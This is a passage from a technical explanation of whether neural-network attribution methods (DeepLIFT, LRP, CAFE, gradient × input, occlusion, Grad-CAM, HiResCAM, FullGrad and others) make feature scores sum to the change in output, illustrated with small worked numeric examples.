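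A fixed total can make scores hard to compare between inputs when the output saturates. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, applied to $x_1 + x_2$. From a reference of $(0,0)$, the output can rise by at most ½. The scores are about $(\tfrac12, 0)$ at $(50, 0)$ and about $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ at $(100, 100)$, so the first feature's score halves even though its value doubles. They therefore attribute the value that enters the sigmoid, called the logit. For a classifier with several classes, they also subtract from each feature's score its mean score over all the classes, so the scores sum to the change in one class's logit minus the average change over all the classes.

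### When inputs cancel

Rescale gives every input to a nonlinear unit the same multiplier, whether the input pushed the unit up or down. Shrikumar and colleagues show what this can hide with a network for the smaller of two numbers:

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \max(0,\; i_1 - i_2).$$

With a reference of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(3, 2)$, the output rises from 0 to 2. The ReLU receives $3 - 2 = 1$ and returns 1, so its multiplier is 1. The first input has a multiplier of 1 along its direct path and −1 along its path through the ReLU. These add to 0, so $i_1$ scores 0. The second input has a multiplier of $(-1)(1)(-1) = 1$ and scores 2. At $(2, 3)$ the ReLU stays at 0, so its multiplier is 0 and the scores are $(2, 0)$. In both cases the smaller input is credited with the whole change, as it is under integrated gradients.

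The RevealCancel rule treats upward and downward pushes separately. Let $\Delta x^+$ be the sum of the positive contributions to the value entering a nonlinear function $f$, and $\Delta x^-$ the sum of the negative ones. The rule divides the change in $y = f(x)$ between them:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\bigr],$$

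$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\bigr].$$

These are Shapley values with two players, the upward push and the downward push. When we add the two lines, the intermediate values cancel and leave $f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)$, which is $\Delta y$. The multiplier is $\Delta y^+/\Delta x^+$ for the positive part and $\Delta y^-/\Delta x^-$ for the negative part.

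For the minimum at $(3, 2)$, $i_1$ contributes 3 to the ReLU's input and $i_2$ contributes −2. The positive part gets $\tfrac12(3 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 2$ and the negative part gets $\tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 3) = -1$. The ReLU's output is subtracted in the final result, so $i_1$ gets an attribution of $3 - 2 = 1$ and $i_2$ gets $0 + 1 = 1$.

| Input | Total change | Rescale | RevealCancel |
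|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 3) | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

At $(2, 3)$ the ReLU's output doesn't change, but RevealCancel assigns 1 and −1 to its two parts. These values cancel in the total but go to different inputs.

In this example RevealCancel matches Baseline Shapley. In general it only approximates Baseline Shapley, because it groups all the pushes in the same direction and splits the group's change in proportion to the size of each push. If the input to the small network is $(1, \tfrac12)$, both inputs push the ReLU down, and RevealCancel gives $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$, the same as Rescale, while Baseline Shapley gives $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$.

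Completeness doesn't determine which multipliers to use when a unit's positive and negative parts cancel exactly. Giving both parts a multiplier of zero in the next linear step would keep the total, but no score would pass through the unit to the inputs behind it. Shrikumar and colleagues instead assign half the weight to the positive side of the next unit and half to the negative side. The parts' contributions to the next unit still sum to zero, and the inputs behind the first unit can now receive scores.

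Shrikumar and colleagues showed the difference in a test on simulated DNA. They trained a network to detect, among other things, whether a sequence contained binding patterns for both the GATA1 and TAL1 proteins. This task resembles the minimum because both patterns must be present. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less. RevealCancel corrected this. The cleanest scores came from using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the sequence. A convolutional unit that stays off may have received only noise. Rescale gives that noise a score of zero, while RevealCancel can give it a positive and a negative score that cancel.

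### Relevance without a reference run

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also makes one backward pass, but it distributes the output $f(x)$ itself and doesn't run the network on a reference. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the basic rule. Let $z_{jk} = x_j w_{jk}$ be what unit $j$ adds to the value entering unit $k$ in the next layer, and let $b_k$ be the bias of $k$. If $k$ holds relevance $R_k$, then unit $j$ receives

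$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_l z_{lk} + b_k}\, R_k.$$

Each unit passes its relevance down to the units below in proportion to what each of them contributed. Without biases, the fractions that each unit $k$ passes down sum to 1. If we sum $R_j$ over the lower layer and swap the order of summation, as in the proof for DeepLIFT, we get $\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k$, so total relevance is conserved.

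With biases, the fractions fall short of 1 by $b_k / (\sum_l z_{lk} + b_k)$, and that share of the relevance goes to the bias. In the small network at $(1, 1)$, the hidden unit is 0, so the entire output of 1 comes from the output unit's bias, and both inputs get a relevance of 0. DeepLIFT gave each input ½ because it compares the hidden unit with its value of 1 at the reference.

The rule is also unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit without a bias receives contributions of 10 and −9.9 and has a relevance of 1. The contributions sum to 0.1, so the inputs get relevances of 100 and −99. These sum to 1, but each is about 100 times the size of the unit's relevance. The ε-rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the relevances are 50 and −49.5. They sum to 0.5, so half of the unit's relevance is lost.

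The stabiliser absorbs a fraction $\varepsilon / (|s| + \varepsilon)$ of a unit's relevance, where $s$ is the sum in the denominator. Samek and colleagues want this effect because it removes relevance where the evidence is weak or contradictory. But the losses compound with depth, so they write conservation with an approximate sign. If every unit in ten successive layers lost 5%, about 60% of the output would reach the inputs. Sarpong and Commey say that LRP satisfies conservation by construction, which is true only without biases and with a negligible stabiliser.

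Samek and colleagues also derive the ε-rule from a local Taylor expansion, which shows where the absorbed relevance goes. At each active ReLU unit, the rule measures the change from a reference point where all the unit's inputs are scaled by $\varepsilon/(s + \varepsilon)$. If the unit has no bias, its value at that point is exactly the relevance that the stabiliser absorbs. Each unit has its own reference point, and these points need not come from any single input to the network. DeepLIFT's attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ because its reference values all come from one run of the network.

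Other LRP rules divide relevance in different proportions. The αβ-rule multiplies a unit's relevance by $\alpha$ and divides the result among the positive contributions, then does the same with $-\beta$ and the negative ones, where $\alpha - \beta = 1$. If a unit receives 5 and −2 and has a relevance of 3, the basic rule returns $(5, -2)$. The αβ-rule returns $(3, 0)$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and $(6, -3)$ with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Each pair sums to 3. But if the unit had no negative contributions, the $-\beta$ share could not be distributed, so with $\alpha = 2$ the unit would pass down 6 instead of 3, unless the software handles this case separately.

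The "flat" rule splits each unit's relevance equally among all the units below and ignores the weights. It still conserves the total, because conservation requires only that the fractions sum to 1. Samek and colleagues list the rule as a way to make heatmaps coarser.

### The same backward pass with different slopes

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and LRP's ε-rule are ordinary backpropagation with one substitution. Backpropagation computes a gradient by multiplying the weights and slopes along each route from an input to the output, then adding the products. Both rules change only the slope at each nonlinear function $f$. Here $s$ is the value that enters $f$, and $s^0$ is its value at the reference.

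| Method | Slope at each nonlinear function | Final factor for feature $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $f'(s)$ | $x_i$ |
| LRP, ε-rule | $f(s)/s$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | $\dfrac{f(s) - f(s^0)}{s - s^0}$ | $x_i - x'_i$ |

DeepLIFT's chain rule for multipliers has the same form as the chain rule for gradients. In LRP, the output unit starts with a relevance of $f(s)$. If the stabiliser is small enough to ignore, the basic rule gives the unit's input $x_j$ the fraction $w_j x_j / s$ of that relevance. The input therefore receives $\frac{f(s)}{s} \cdot w_j \cdot x_j$, a slope times a weight times a value. The same step works in each layer below. Ancona and colleagues could therefore implement both methods by overriding a few gradient functions in standard software.

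For a ReLU, $f(s)/s$ equals the derivative, which is 1 when $s$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. LRP with the ε-rule is therefore the same as gradient × input. If the network also has no biases, a zero reference makes every unit zero, so DeepLIFT's slopes match as well. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions too, because scaling the input of such a network by a positive number scales the output by the same number, so the gradient stays constant along the line from zero. The network for the minimum uses ReLUs and has no biases, so all four methods give $(0, 2)$ at $(3, 2)$.

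LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference no longer agree when the activation function isn't zero at zero. A sigmoid is ½ at zero, so LRP's slope, $f(s)/s$, grows without limit as the input $s$ approaches zero. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2.99 to a sigmoid's input. Then $s = 0.01$, the output is about 0.5025, and LRP's slope is about 50.25. LRP's scores are about 150.75 and −150.25, which sum to the output, as conservation requires. DeepLIFT uses a slope of about 0.25 and gives scores of about 0.75 and −0.7475, which sum to 0.0025, the change in the output from its value at zero. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP's scores for sigmoid networks were not meaningful in practice and suspected that this growth was the cause.

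Rescale's slope is the average slope of $f$ between $s^0$ and $s$, which makes DeepLIFT a fast approximation of integrated gradients. The two agree exactly when each route through the network meets only one nonlinear function and the rest is linear. With more, DeepLIFT multiplies averages, whereas integrated gradients averages products. Let

$$u = \max(0,\; x_1 - 1), \qquad z = \max(0,\; u + x_2 - 1),$$

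and move from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, so that $z$ rises from 0 to 1. Both ReLUs have an average slope of ½. DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ a score of $2 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ and $x_2$ a score of $1 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. On the straight path, $z$ starts to rise only in the last third, when $u$ is already rising at its full slope of 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. Both sum to 1.

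The two methods mostly gave similar results on the image and text classifiers that Ancona and colleagues tested. They differed on a recurrent network that multiplies units together, for which these rules don't keep the total.

### Keeping positive and negative effects apart

When two features cancel inside a unit, a single score per feature can fail to show the effect of either. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy unit for the risk of a heart attack, $\max(0,\; 0.9x_1 - x_2)$. The first feature is chest pain, and the second is that the pain gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. If a patient has both, the unit returns 0, and gradient-based methods, including Rescale, give both features 0. RevealCancel gives 0.45 and −0.45. Dejl and colleagues consider these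 scores too small, because $x_2$ lowered the output by 0.9.

Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE) gives each unit two non-negative numbers, a positive score and a negative score. The positive score minus the negative score must equal the unit's change from its reference value. In a linear layer, a positive weight passes each score on as the same type, and a negative weight switches the type. CAFE treats biases as extra contributions with their own scores.

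The nonlinear step is harder. Dejl and colleagues define it for any activation function, and their definition simplifies for a ReLU with a zero reference. Let $P$ and $N$ be the positive and negative scores that enter the ReLU, and let $c$, between 0 and 1, set how much cancelled effects count.

| | Positive score out | Negative score out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P > N$, the unit is on | $P$ | $N$ | $P - N$ |
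| $P \le N$, the unit is off | $cP$ | $cP$ | 0 |

In both rows, the difference is the ReLU's true output for any value of $c$. CAFE can record cancelled effects because it adds the same amount to the positive and negative scores. The backward pass then divides each score among the features and biases in proportion to what they contributed. For the patient with both symptoms, $P = 0.9$ and $N = 1$. With $c = 1$, chest pain gets a positive score of 0.9 and the breathing symptom gets a negative score of 0.9.

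The total that CAFE keeps is slightly different from DeepLIFT's. Dejl and colleagues measure the change from the output that the network would have at the reference if all its biases were zero, and they count the biases' scores in the sum. Their example is a network that returns 1 when two binary inputs match:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) - \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1).$$

At $(1, 1)$ with $c = 1$, each input gets a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 1, and the biases get a positive score of 1. The sum is 1, although the output is the same at $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and the total change is 0. In this case the features' own scores still sum to the total change, but nothing guarantees that. In the small network at $(1, 1)$, where the total change is 1, the split between features and biases depends on $c$:

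| $c$ | Net score of each input | Net score of the biases | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 |

The share of the change that the features account for ranges from none at one end to all at the other, but CAFE's own completeness condition holds throughout.

CAFE can also limit scores that are far larger than anything the unit could produce. Dejl and colleagues describe a unit with a GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU but slightly negative for negative inputs. The unit's output rises by 0.11, and Rescale gives its two features scores of −5.66 and 5.77. CAFE with $c = 0$ caps each effect at the largest change it could have caused, and gives −0.05 and 0.16, which also sum to 0.11.

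Cancelled effects appear to be common in trained networks. Dejl and colleagues estimate that 49% of the neurons in their ordinary networks, and 30% in their transformers for tabular data, take part in conflicts. They count neurons that are off despite nonzero inputs. This measure is rough because a neuron with only negative inputs is off without any conflict. They also tested how well the scores predicted a model's output after large changes to the input. CAFE with $c = \tfrac12$ matched or beat every comparably fast method on all seven data sets for ordinary networks and on five of the seven for transformers. Setting $c = \tfrac12$ usually worked better than $c = 1$, which Dejl and colleagues attribute to noise in the more complex conflicts of real data.

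A high $c$ can also credit effects that can never appear in the network's output. The function $\max(0,\; -\max(0,\; 1 - x))$ is 0 for every $x$. At $x = 1$, CAFE with $c = 1$ gives $x$ a score of 1 and the bias a score of −1. The scores sum to 0, as completeness requires, but $x$ has no effect on the output, so its score violates Dummy. The rules work on one unit at a time, so they credit a cancelled effect that is real at each unit but irrelevant once the two units are combined.

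## Which methods do not add up, and by how much?

Many popular attribution methods are simpler than integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, and their design does not constrain the sum of the scores. Their completeness gaps are often easy to calculate by hand. The product $x_1x_2$ and the small ReLU network show most of the problems. In both examples, the output changes by 1 when the input moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

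### Gradients

A plain gradient is a list of rates, so its entries can have different units and their sum has no meaning. The model $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$ has the gradient $(3, -2)$, which sums to 1, while its output rises by 7 between $(1,1)$ and $(4,2)$. If $x_1$ is a length and its unit changes from metres to centimetres, its weight becomes 0.03 and the gradient sums to −1.97, but the output still rises by 7.

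Gradient × input removes the units by multiplying each rate by the feature's value, or by its difference from the reference. The sum is then the change we would see if the gradient at the input had applied all the way from the reference. To find the gap, extend the tangent at $x$ back to $x'$, where it has the value

$$T = f(x) - \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The gap is $f(x') - T$. If the output curves upwards along the line from the reference to the input, the tangent is below $f(x')$ when it reaches the reference, and the scores sum to too much. If the output levels off, they sum to too little. The product equals $t^2$ along this line, and its tangent at $t = 1$ falls to −1 at $t = 0$, so the gap is 1. The scores are $(1, 1)$. In the small network, the tangent is flat at 1, so the scores are $(0, 0)$ and the gap is −1.

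For some models the gap is exactly zero. Suppose that multiplying every feature by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda$ too, so $f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$ and then setting $\lambda = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = f(x).$$

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. A ReLU network without biases satisfies the condition, because scaling the input to any linear layer or ReLU by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. The network's output at zero is also zero, so gradient × input is complete for a zero reference, leaving aside inputs that lie exactly on a kink. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, multiplying by the features' values implicitly uses a zero reference.

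If scaling the inputs by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^d$ instead, the scores sum to $d$ times the output. The product has $d = 2$, so its scores sum to 2. The expenditure $a \cdot p \cdot c$ from the purchasing example has $d = 3$. With a baseline of zero, each factor would get the full expenditure of 90, and the scores would sum to 270.

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but drops any negative signal that reaches a ReLU on the way back. For example, the network $i_1 - \max(0,\; i_1 - i_2)$ computes the smaller of two numbers. Because the ReLU's output is subtracted, the signal that reaches it is −1, and guided backpropagation drops it. Only the direct route from $i_1$ is left, so at $(3, 2)$ the method gives $(1, 0)$, while the true gradient is $(0, 1)$. Multiplying by the inputs gives attributions of $(3, 0)$, which sum to 3, but the total change in the output is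 2. The larger number receives the entire attribution, although a small change in it would not affect the output.

Deconvolutional networks, an older method, also drop negative signals, but they ignore whether the ReLU was on. For $\max(0, x - 10)$ at $x = 5$, they give a slope of 1 even though the output stays at 0 when $x$ changes slightly.

### Removing or adding one feature at a time

Occlusion sets one feature to its reference value and records how far the output falls. Insertion starts from the reference, sets one feature to its actual value, and records how far the output rises.

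| Method | Product: scores | Gap | Small network: scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | −1 |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | −1 |
| Insertion | (0, 0) | −1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

With two features, the gaps of occlusion and insertion are equal and opposite. Moving $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second produces the insertion score of $x_1$ and then the occlusion score of $x_2$, and these two sum to the total change. The other order gives the remaining two scores, which also sum to the total. A feature's Baseline Shapley value averages over the two orders, so it is the mean of the feature's insertion and occlusion scores.

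For more features, we need to know how much of the output comes from each combination. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, divide the total change into an independent effect $\psi(i)$ for each feature and an interaction effect $J(S)$ for each group $S$ of two or more:

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S| > 1} J(S).$$

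The independent effect is what the feature does on its own, which is its insertion score. The interaction effect is whatever a group adds beyond the effects of all its smaller subsets. For two features it is

$$J(\{1,2\}) = f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1, x'_2) - f(x'_1, x_2) + f(x'_1, x'_2).$$

This is 1 for the product and −1 for the small network.

Occlusion gives each feature its independent effect plus the full value of every interaction it takes part in. An interaction among three features is therefore counted three times, and the sum of the scores differs from the change in output by $\sum_S (|S| - 1)\,J(S)$. In the purchasing example, expenditure is linear in each factor, so the naive scores were occlusion scores and had this gap. Insertion leaves out every interaction.

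Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a toy classifier for study rooms, $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each feature is 1 if the object is in the picture. With all three present, the output is 5. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, which sum to 9. Shapley values split the interaction term equally among the three objects, giving the book $3\tfrac23$ and the desk and lamp $\tfrac23$ each.

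Occluding whole patches of an image can add another error. If every pixel in a patch receives the patch's full score, the sum counts even independent effects once for each pixel in the patch. For example, if only one pixel in a two-by-two patch affects the output, and its effect is 1, all four pixels receive a score of 1 and the attributions sum to 4.

### A test for any method

Deng and colleagues show that many methods work by giving feature $i$ some fraction of each effect, and that they differ in the fractions they choose. If the fractions of every effect total one across the features, the scores sum to all the independent effects plus all the interactions, which is the total change. If a method uses fixed fractions that don't total one for some effect, its scores can still sum to the total change on a particular model because the errors cancel, but they won't on a model that contains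 only that effect.

Some methods treat parts of the same interaction differently, so the test sometimes has to split interactions into smaller parts. For a smooth model, these parts are the terms of the Taylor series around the reference, and $\kappa_i$ is the power of feature $i$ in a term. For example, with a zero reference, the term $x_1^2x_2$ has $\kappa_1 = 2$ and $\kappa_2 = 1$.

| Method | Share of an interaction term for feature $i$ in $S$ | Sum of the shares | Shares of $x_1^2x_2$ |
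|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | $1/\lvert S\rvert$ | 1 | ½, ½ |
| Integrated gradients | $\kappa_i / \sum_j \kappa_j$ | 1 | ⅔, ⅓ |
| Occlusion | 1 | $\lvert S\rvert$ | 1, 1 |
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | $\kappa_i$ | $\sum_j \kappa_j$ | 2, 1 |

The last row follows because $x_1$ times the derivative of $x_1^2x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $2x_1^2x_2$. Gradient × input makes the same mistake with curved functions of one feature. It gives $x^2$ a score of $2x^2$, whereas the other four methods get this case right.

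Deng and colleagues nevertheless list gradient × input as meeting their condition of "complete allocation". They analyse it as an explanation of a linear approximation of the model, which has no interactions to divide. They count what the approximation leaves out separately, as approximation error, and gradient × input fails that condition. A method's scores are guaranteed to sum to the total change only if it meets both conditions.

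A method can pass both and still assign shares to the wrong features. The αβ-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation passes both, but within a layer it can assign part of an interaction between negative contributors to a positive contributor that was not involved.

ReLU networks have no Taylor series at their kinks, but $J(S)$ still exists for them because it needs only outputs. Deng and colleagues checked their formulas on a three-layer sigmoid network trained on handwritten digits. First- and second-order terms alone reproduced the scores of seven methods to within 2.7%. But the reference in this test was the input plus random noise, so if the noise was small, the omitted higher-order terms would have been small too.

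All the rows of the table agree when the model is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, because such a model has no interactions or curves. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) applies this to explanations in terms of concepts such as "wheel". An encoder turns one of the network's hidden layers into concept values, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation of the layer. If every step from the concept values to the output is affine, then insertion, occlusion and gradient × input give identical scores with no gap.

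These scores add up to the output of the reconstructed model, which can differ from the output of the original. In tests on an image classifier with four kinds of affine decoder, reconstruction was the only source of error apart from rounding. Kůr and colleagues also bound the gap for models that aren't affine. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the gap is at most $M$ times the squared length of the vector of concept values. For the product, this bound is 2 and the actual gap is 1. With a nonlinear decoder on the image classifier, their bound on the overall error was hundreds to thousands of times the actual error.

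### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, small grids in which each cell corresponds to a region of the image. Grad-CAM scores the cells of a grid, and software then enlarges the result and lays it over the image. Let $A^k_p$ be the value of feature map $k$ at cell $p$, and $g^k_p$ the derivative of the class score with respect to it. Grad-CAM first averages the derivatives over the $N$ cells of each map, then multiplies:

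$$\text{Grad-CAM}_p = \sum_k \bar g^k A^k_p, \qquad \bar g^k = \frac1N\sum_p g^k_p.$$

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging:

$$\text{HiResCAM}_p = \sum_k g^k_p A^k_p.$$

If a single linear layer follows the feature maps, the class score is $s = \sum_k\sum_p w^k_p A^k_p + b$, and its derivative with respect to $A^k_p$ is the weight $w^k_p$. The HiResCAM scores then sum to $s - b$, which is the change in the class score from its value when all feature maps are zero. There may be no actual image that produces all-zero feature maps.

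To see what averaging loses, take one feature map and write $\bar A$ for its mean. Multiplying out the deviations from the means gives

$$\sum_p (g_p - \bar g)(A_p - \bar A) = \sum_p g_pA_p - N\bar g\bar A.$$

The first term on the right is the sum of the HiResCAM scores, and $N\bar g\bar A$ is the sum of the Grad-CAM scores. The left side is $N$ times the covariance between the derivatives and the activations. Grad-CAM's gap is therefore the negative of this quantity, summed over the feature maps. Grad-CAM's scores have the right total only if the covariances sum to zero.

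Two cells are enough for an example. Suppose the model has one feature map and no bias, and the final layer uses only the first cell:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 | |
| Weight | 2 | 0 | |
| HiResCAM | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The class score is 6 and Grad-CAM's gap is −2. If we swap the activations, the class score drops to 2, but Grad-CAM's scores are $(1, 3)$ and still sum to 4, so the gap becomes 2. Grad-CAM now gives the highest score to the cell that has no effect on the class score.

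Draelos and Carin found the same effect in chest scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for findings the model located in the lungs. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes it as a violation of the Dummy axiom that arises when the gradient varies across positions, as it commonly does when explaining deeper layers. The paper fixes this by applying integrated gradients to the feature maps, which also makes the attributions sum to the change in the model's output.

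The two methods give the same scores if the network averages each feature map before its final linear layer, as many common image classifiers do. Every cell in a map then has the same derivative, $w^k/N$, so the covariance is zero. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), was built for these networks. Draelos and Carin's formula for CAM multiplies each map by $w^k$ instead of $w^k/N$, so the scores sum to $N$ times the class score, excluding the bias, or 49 times on a seven-by-seven grid.

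If several layers follow the feature maps, HiResCAM is gradient × input applied to a hidden layer, and it has the same gap. Draelos and Carin recommend it only when a single linear layer follows. The usual display steps also change the sum. Replacing negative scores with zero turns $(6, -2)$ into $(6, 0)$, which raises the sum from 4 to 6. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 means the scores are no longer in the units of the model's output.

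A complete map doesn't necessarily look better. On photographs with outlined objects, Grad-CAM's maps from one network overlapped the objects by 31.8% on average, against 29.1% for HiResCAM's, and people usually judged Grad-CAM's maps to be larger and smoother. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap can't measure whether an explanation is correct, because a model may recognise a train by its tracks, which are outside the train's outline.

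Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, extend the requirement to networks that classify every pixel of a street scene. Each output pixel gets its own map, which must sum to that pixel's score. With averaged gradients, nearly the whole image seemed to contribute to the road markings. The map was more plausible without averaging, but they warn that it can still fail to sum to the score in their network, and they attribute this to layers such as max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each window) and concatenation. Neither should cause a gap by itself, since doubling the inputs to either one doubles its output. Biases and connections that bypass the layer being scored are more likely causes.

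They also criticise two relatives of Grad-CAM that don't use gradients. RelevanceCAM averages relevance scores over each map, and ScoreCAM weights each map by how much it raises the model's confidence. None of these methods makes the attributions sum to a fixed total, so Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues instead compared activations and weights directly across networks trained on 1, 3 and 25 colour bands.

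### Where the biases' share goes

A single bias can make the gap for gradient × input much larger than the change in output the method is supposed to explain. For the earlier unit $\max(0, x - 10)$, the gap is 10 whenever the unit is on, however small its output. Shrikumar and colleagues assign the missing −10 to the bias.

FullGrad does this for every bias in the network. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, write its decomposition as

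$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_b b\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b},$$

where the second sum runs over all the biases. They prove it for networks built from linear layers, convolutions and ReLUs, including those with skip connections, though it fails when a network multiplies or divides its branches. For ReLU networks, it also follows from Euler's theorem. Doubling the features alone doesn't double the output of a network with biases, but doubling the features and all the biases together does.

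We can get the same result by rewriting the network without biases. For each bias, we add an extra input fixed at 1, carry it unchanged to the bias's layer, and use the bias as its weight there. The network still computes the same function, and gradient × input is now complete for a zero reference. The scores of the extra inputs are FullGrad's bias terms.

FullGrad and DeepLIFT differ in how they treat the rewritten network's extra inputs. FullGrad's scores sum to the output itself, which amounts to giving these inputs a reference value of 0. In DeepLIFT they are 1 in both runs, so they never receive a score. In the small network at $(1,1)$, FullGrad gives both features 0 and the output unit's bias 1. At $(0,0)$, it gives the hidden unit's bias −1 and the output unit's bias 1. Only the features changed between the two points, but the only score that changed was the hidden unit's bias score.

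A third possibility is to divide the bias among the features in proportion to their contributions. For $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$ at $(4, 2)$, where the output is 13, the three treatments give:

| Treatment of the bias | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 12 | −4 | 5 | 13 |
| Divided among the features | 19.5 | −6.5 | none | 13 |
| Cancelled by a zero reference | 12 | −4 | none | 8 |

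Dividing the bias among the features can greatly exaggerate small contributions. If two features contribute 0.06 and 0.04 to a unit with a bias of 9.9, the unit's value is 10 and the features' scores become 6 and 4.

### Scores that only rank

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give up completeness on purpose. Their method scores the internal components of a language model, such as neurons, by how important they are for a given task. Each training step picks a random budget $k$. A component with score $s$ keeps a fraction $\sigma(s + c_k)$ of its own value, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and the rest comes from its value in a run on a different prompt. The constant $c_k$ makes the fractions add up to $k$. Training adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer as well as possible at every budget.

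If we add 7 to every score, $c_k$ falls by 7 and the fractions stay the same, so only the differences between scores matter and their sum is arbitrary. With ordinary gradient descent from scores of zero, the sum stays at 0, so the completeness gap is minus the total change. For example, if a model has only one component, completeness requires that component's score to equal the whole change, but its fraction always equals the budget, so its score stays at 0.

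The method is still closely related to integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of gradient descent, the expected scores are approximately proportional to a weighted form of integrated gradients with the mean score subtracted from each component. Subtracting the mean makes the scores sum to zero but doesn't change their ranking. On a benchmark that keeps only the top-ranked components and measures how well the model still performs, the method averaged 5.6 and the runner-up averaged 1.95. The benchmark uses only the ranking, so a correct total would not have improved the result.

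## Which ways of joining two branches keep the total?

Many networks send a value through parallel branches and then merge the results by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one. DeepLIFT's chain rule preserves the total through such a network if the merge has an exact local rule, which assigns the branches shares that sum to the change in the merge's output. An exact rule is easy to find when the merge acts on each coordinate separately, but the ordinary gradient often isn't exact.

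An element-wise merge computes $y_k = g(a_k, b_k)$, so each output depends on just two numbers, and its change has to be split between only those two. Suppose we have multipliers $p_k$ and $q_k$ with

$$p_k\,\Delta a_k + q_k\,\Delta b_k = \Delta y_k$$

for every coordinate $k$. The chain rule for multipliers then takes the total back to the inputs, whatever multipliers $m_k$ the later layers give the outputs $y_k$. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, state the same condition for a whole network: every operation needs an exact local rule, and the multipliers must be added once wherever a value feeds several operations.

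If the local rule has error $e_k$ in coordinate $k$ and everything else is exact, the completeness gap is $\sum_k m_k e_k$. The terms in this sum can cancel, so a correct total for one input doesn't prove that the rule is exact.

Giving each of the two numbers its Baseline Shapley value, as if they were the only two features, keeps the total for almost any $g$. This takes four values of $g$, one for each combination of reference and actual values, so it fails only if $g$ is undefined at one of those points. DeepLIFT already has two of the values from its two runs, and one vectorised calculation covers all the coordinates. By contrast, a merge that mixed all the coordinates of two branches of length 1,000 would have $2^{2000}$ combinations to consider. A number that hasn't changed gets a share of zero, as multipliers require.

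An exact rule still leaves one free choice per coordinate, because any share for $a$ is allowed if $b$ gets the remainder.

### Sums and concatenation

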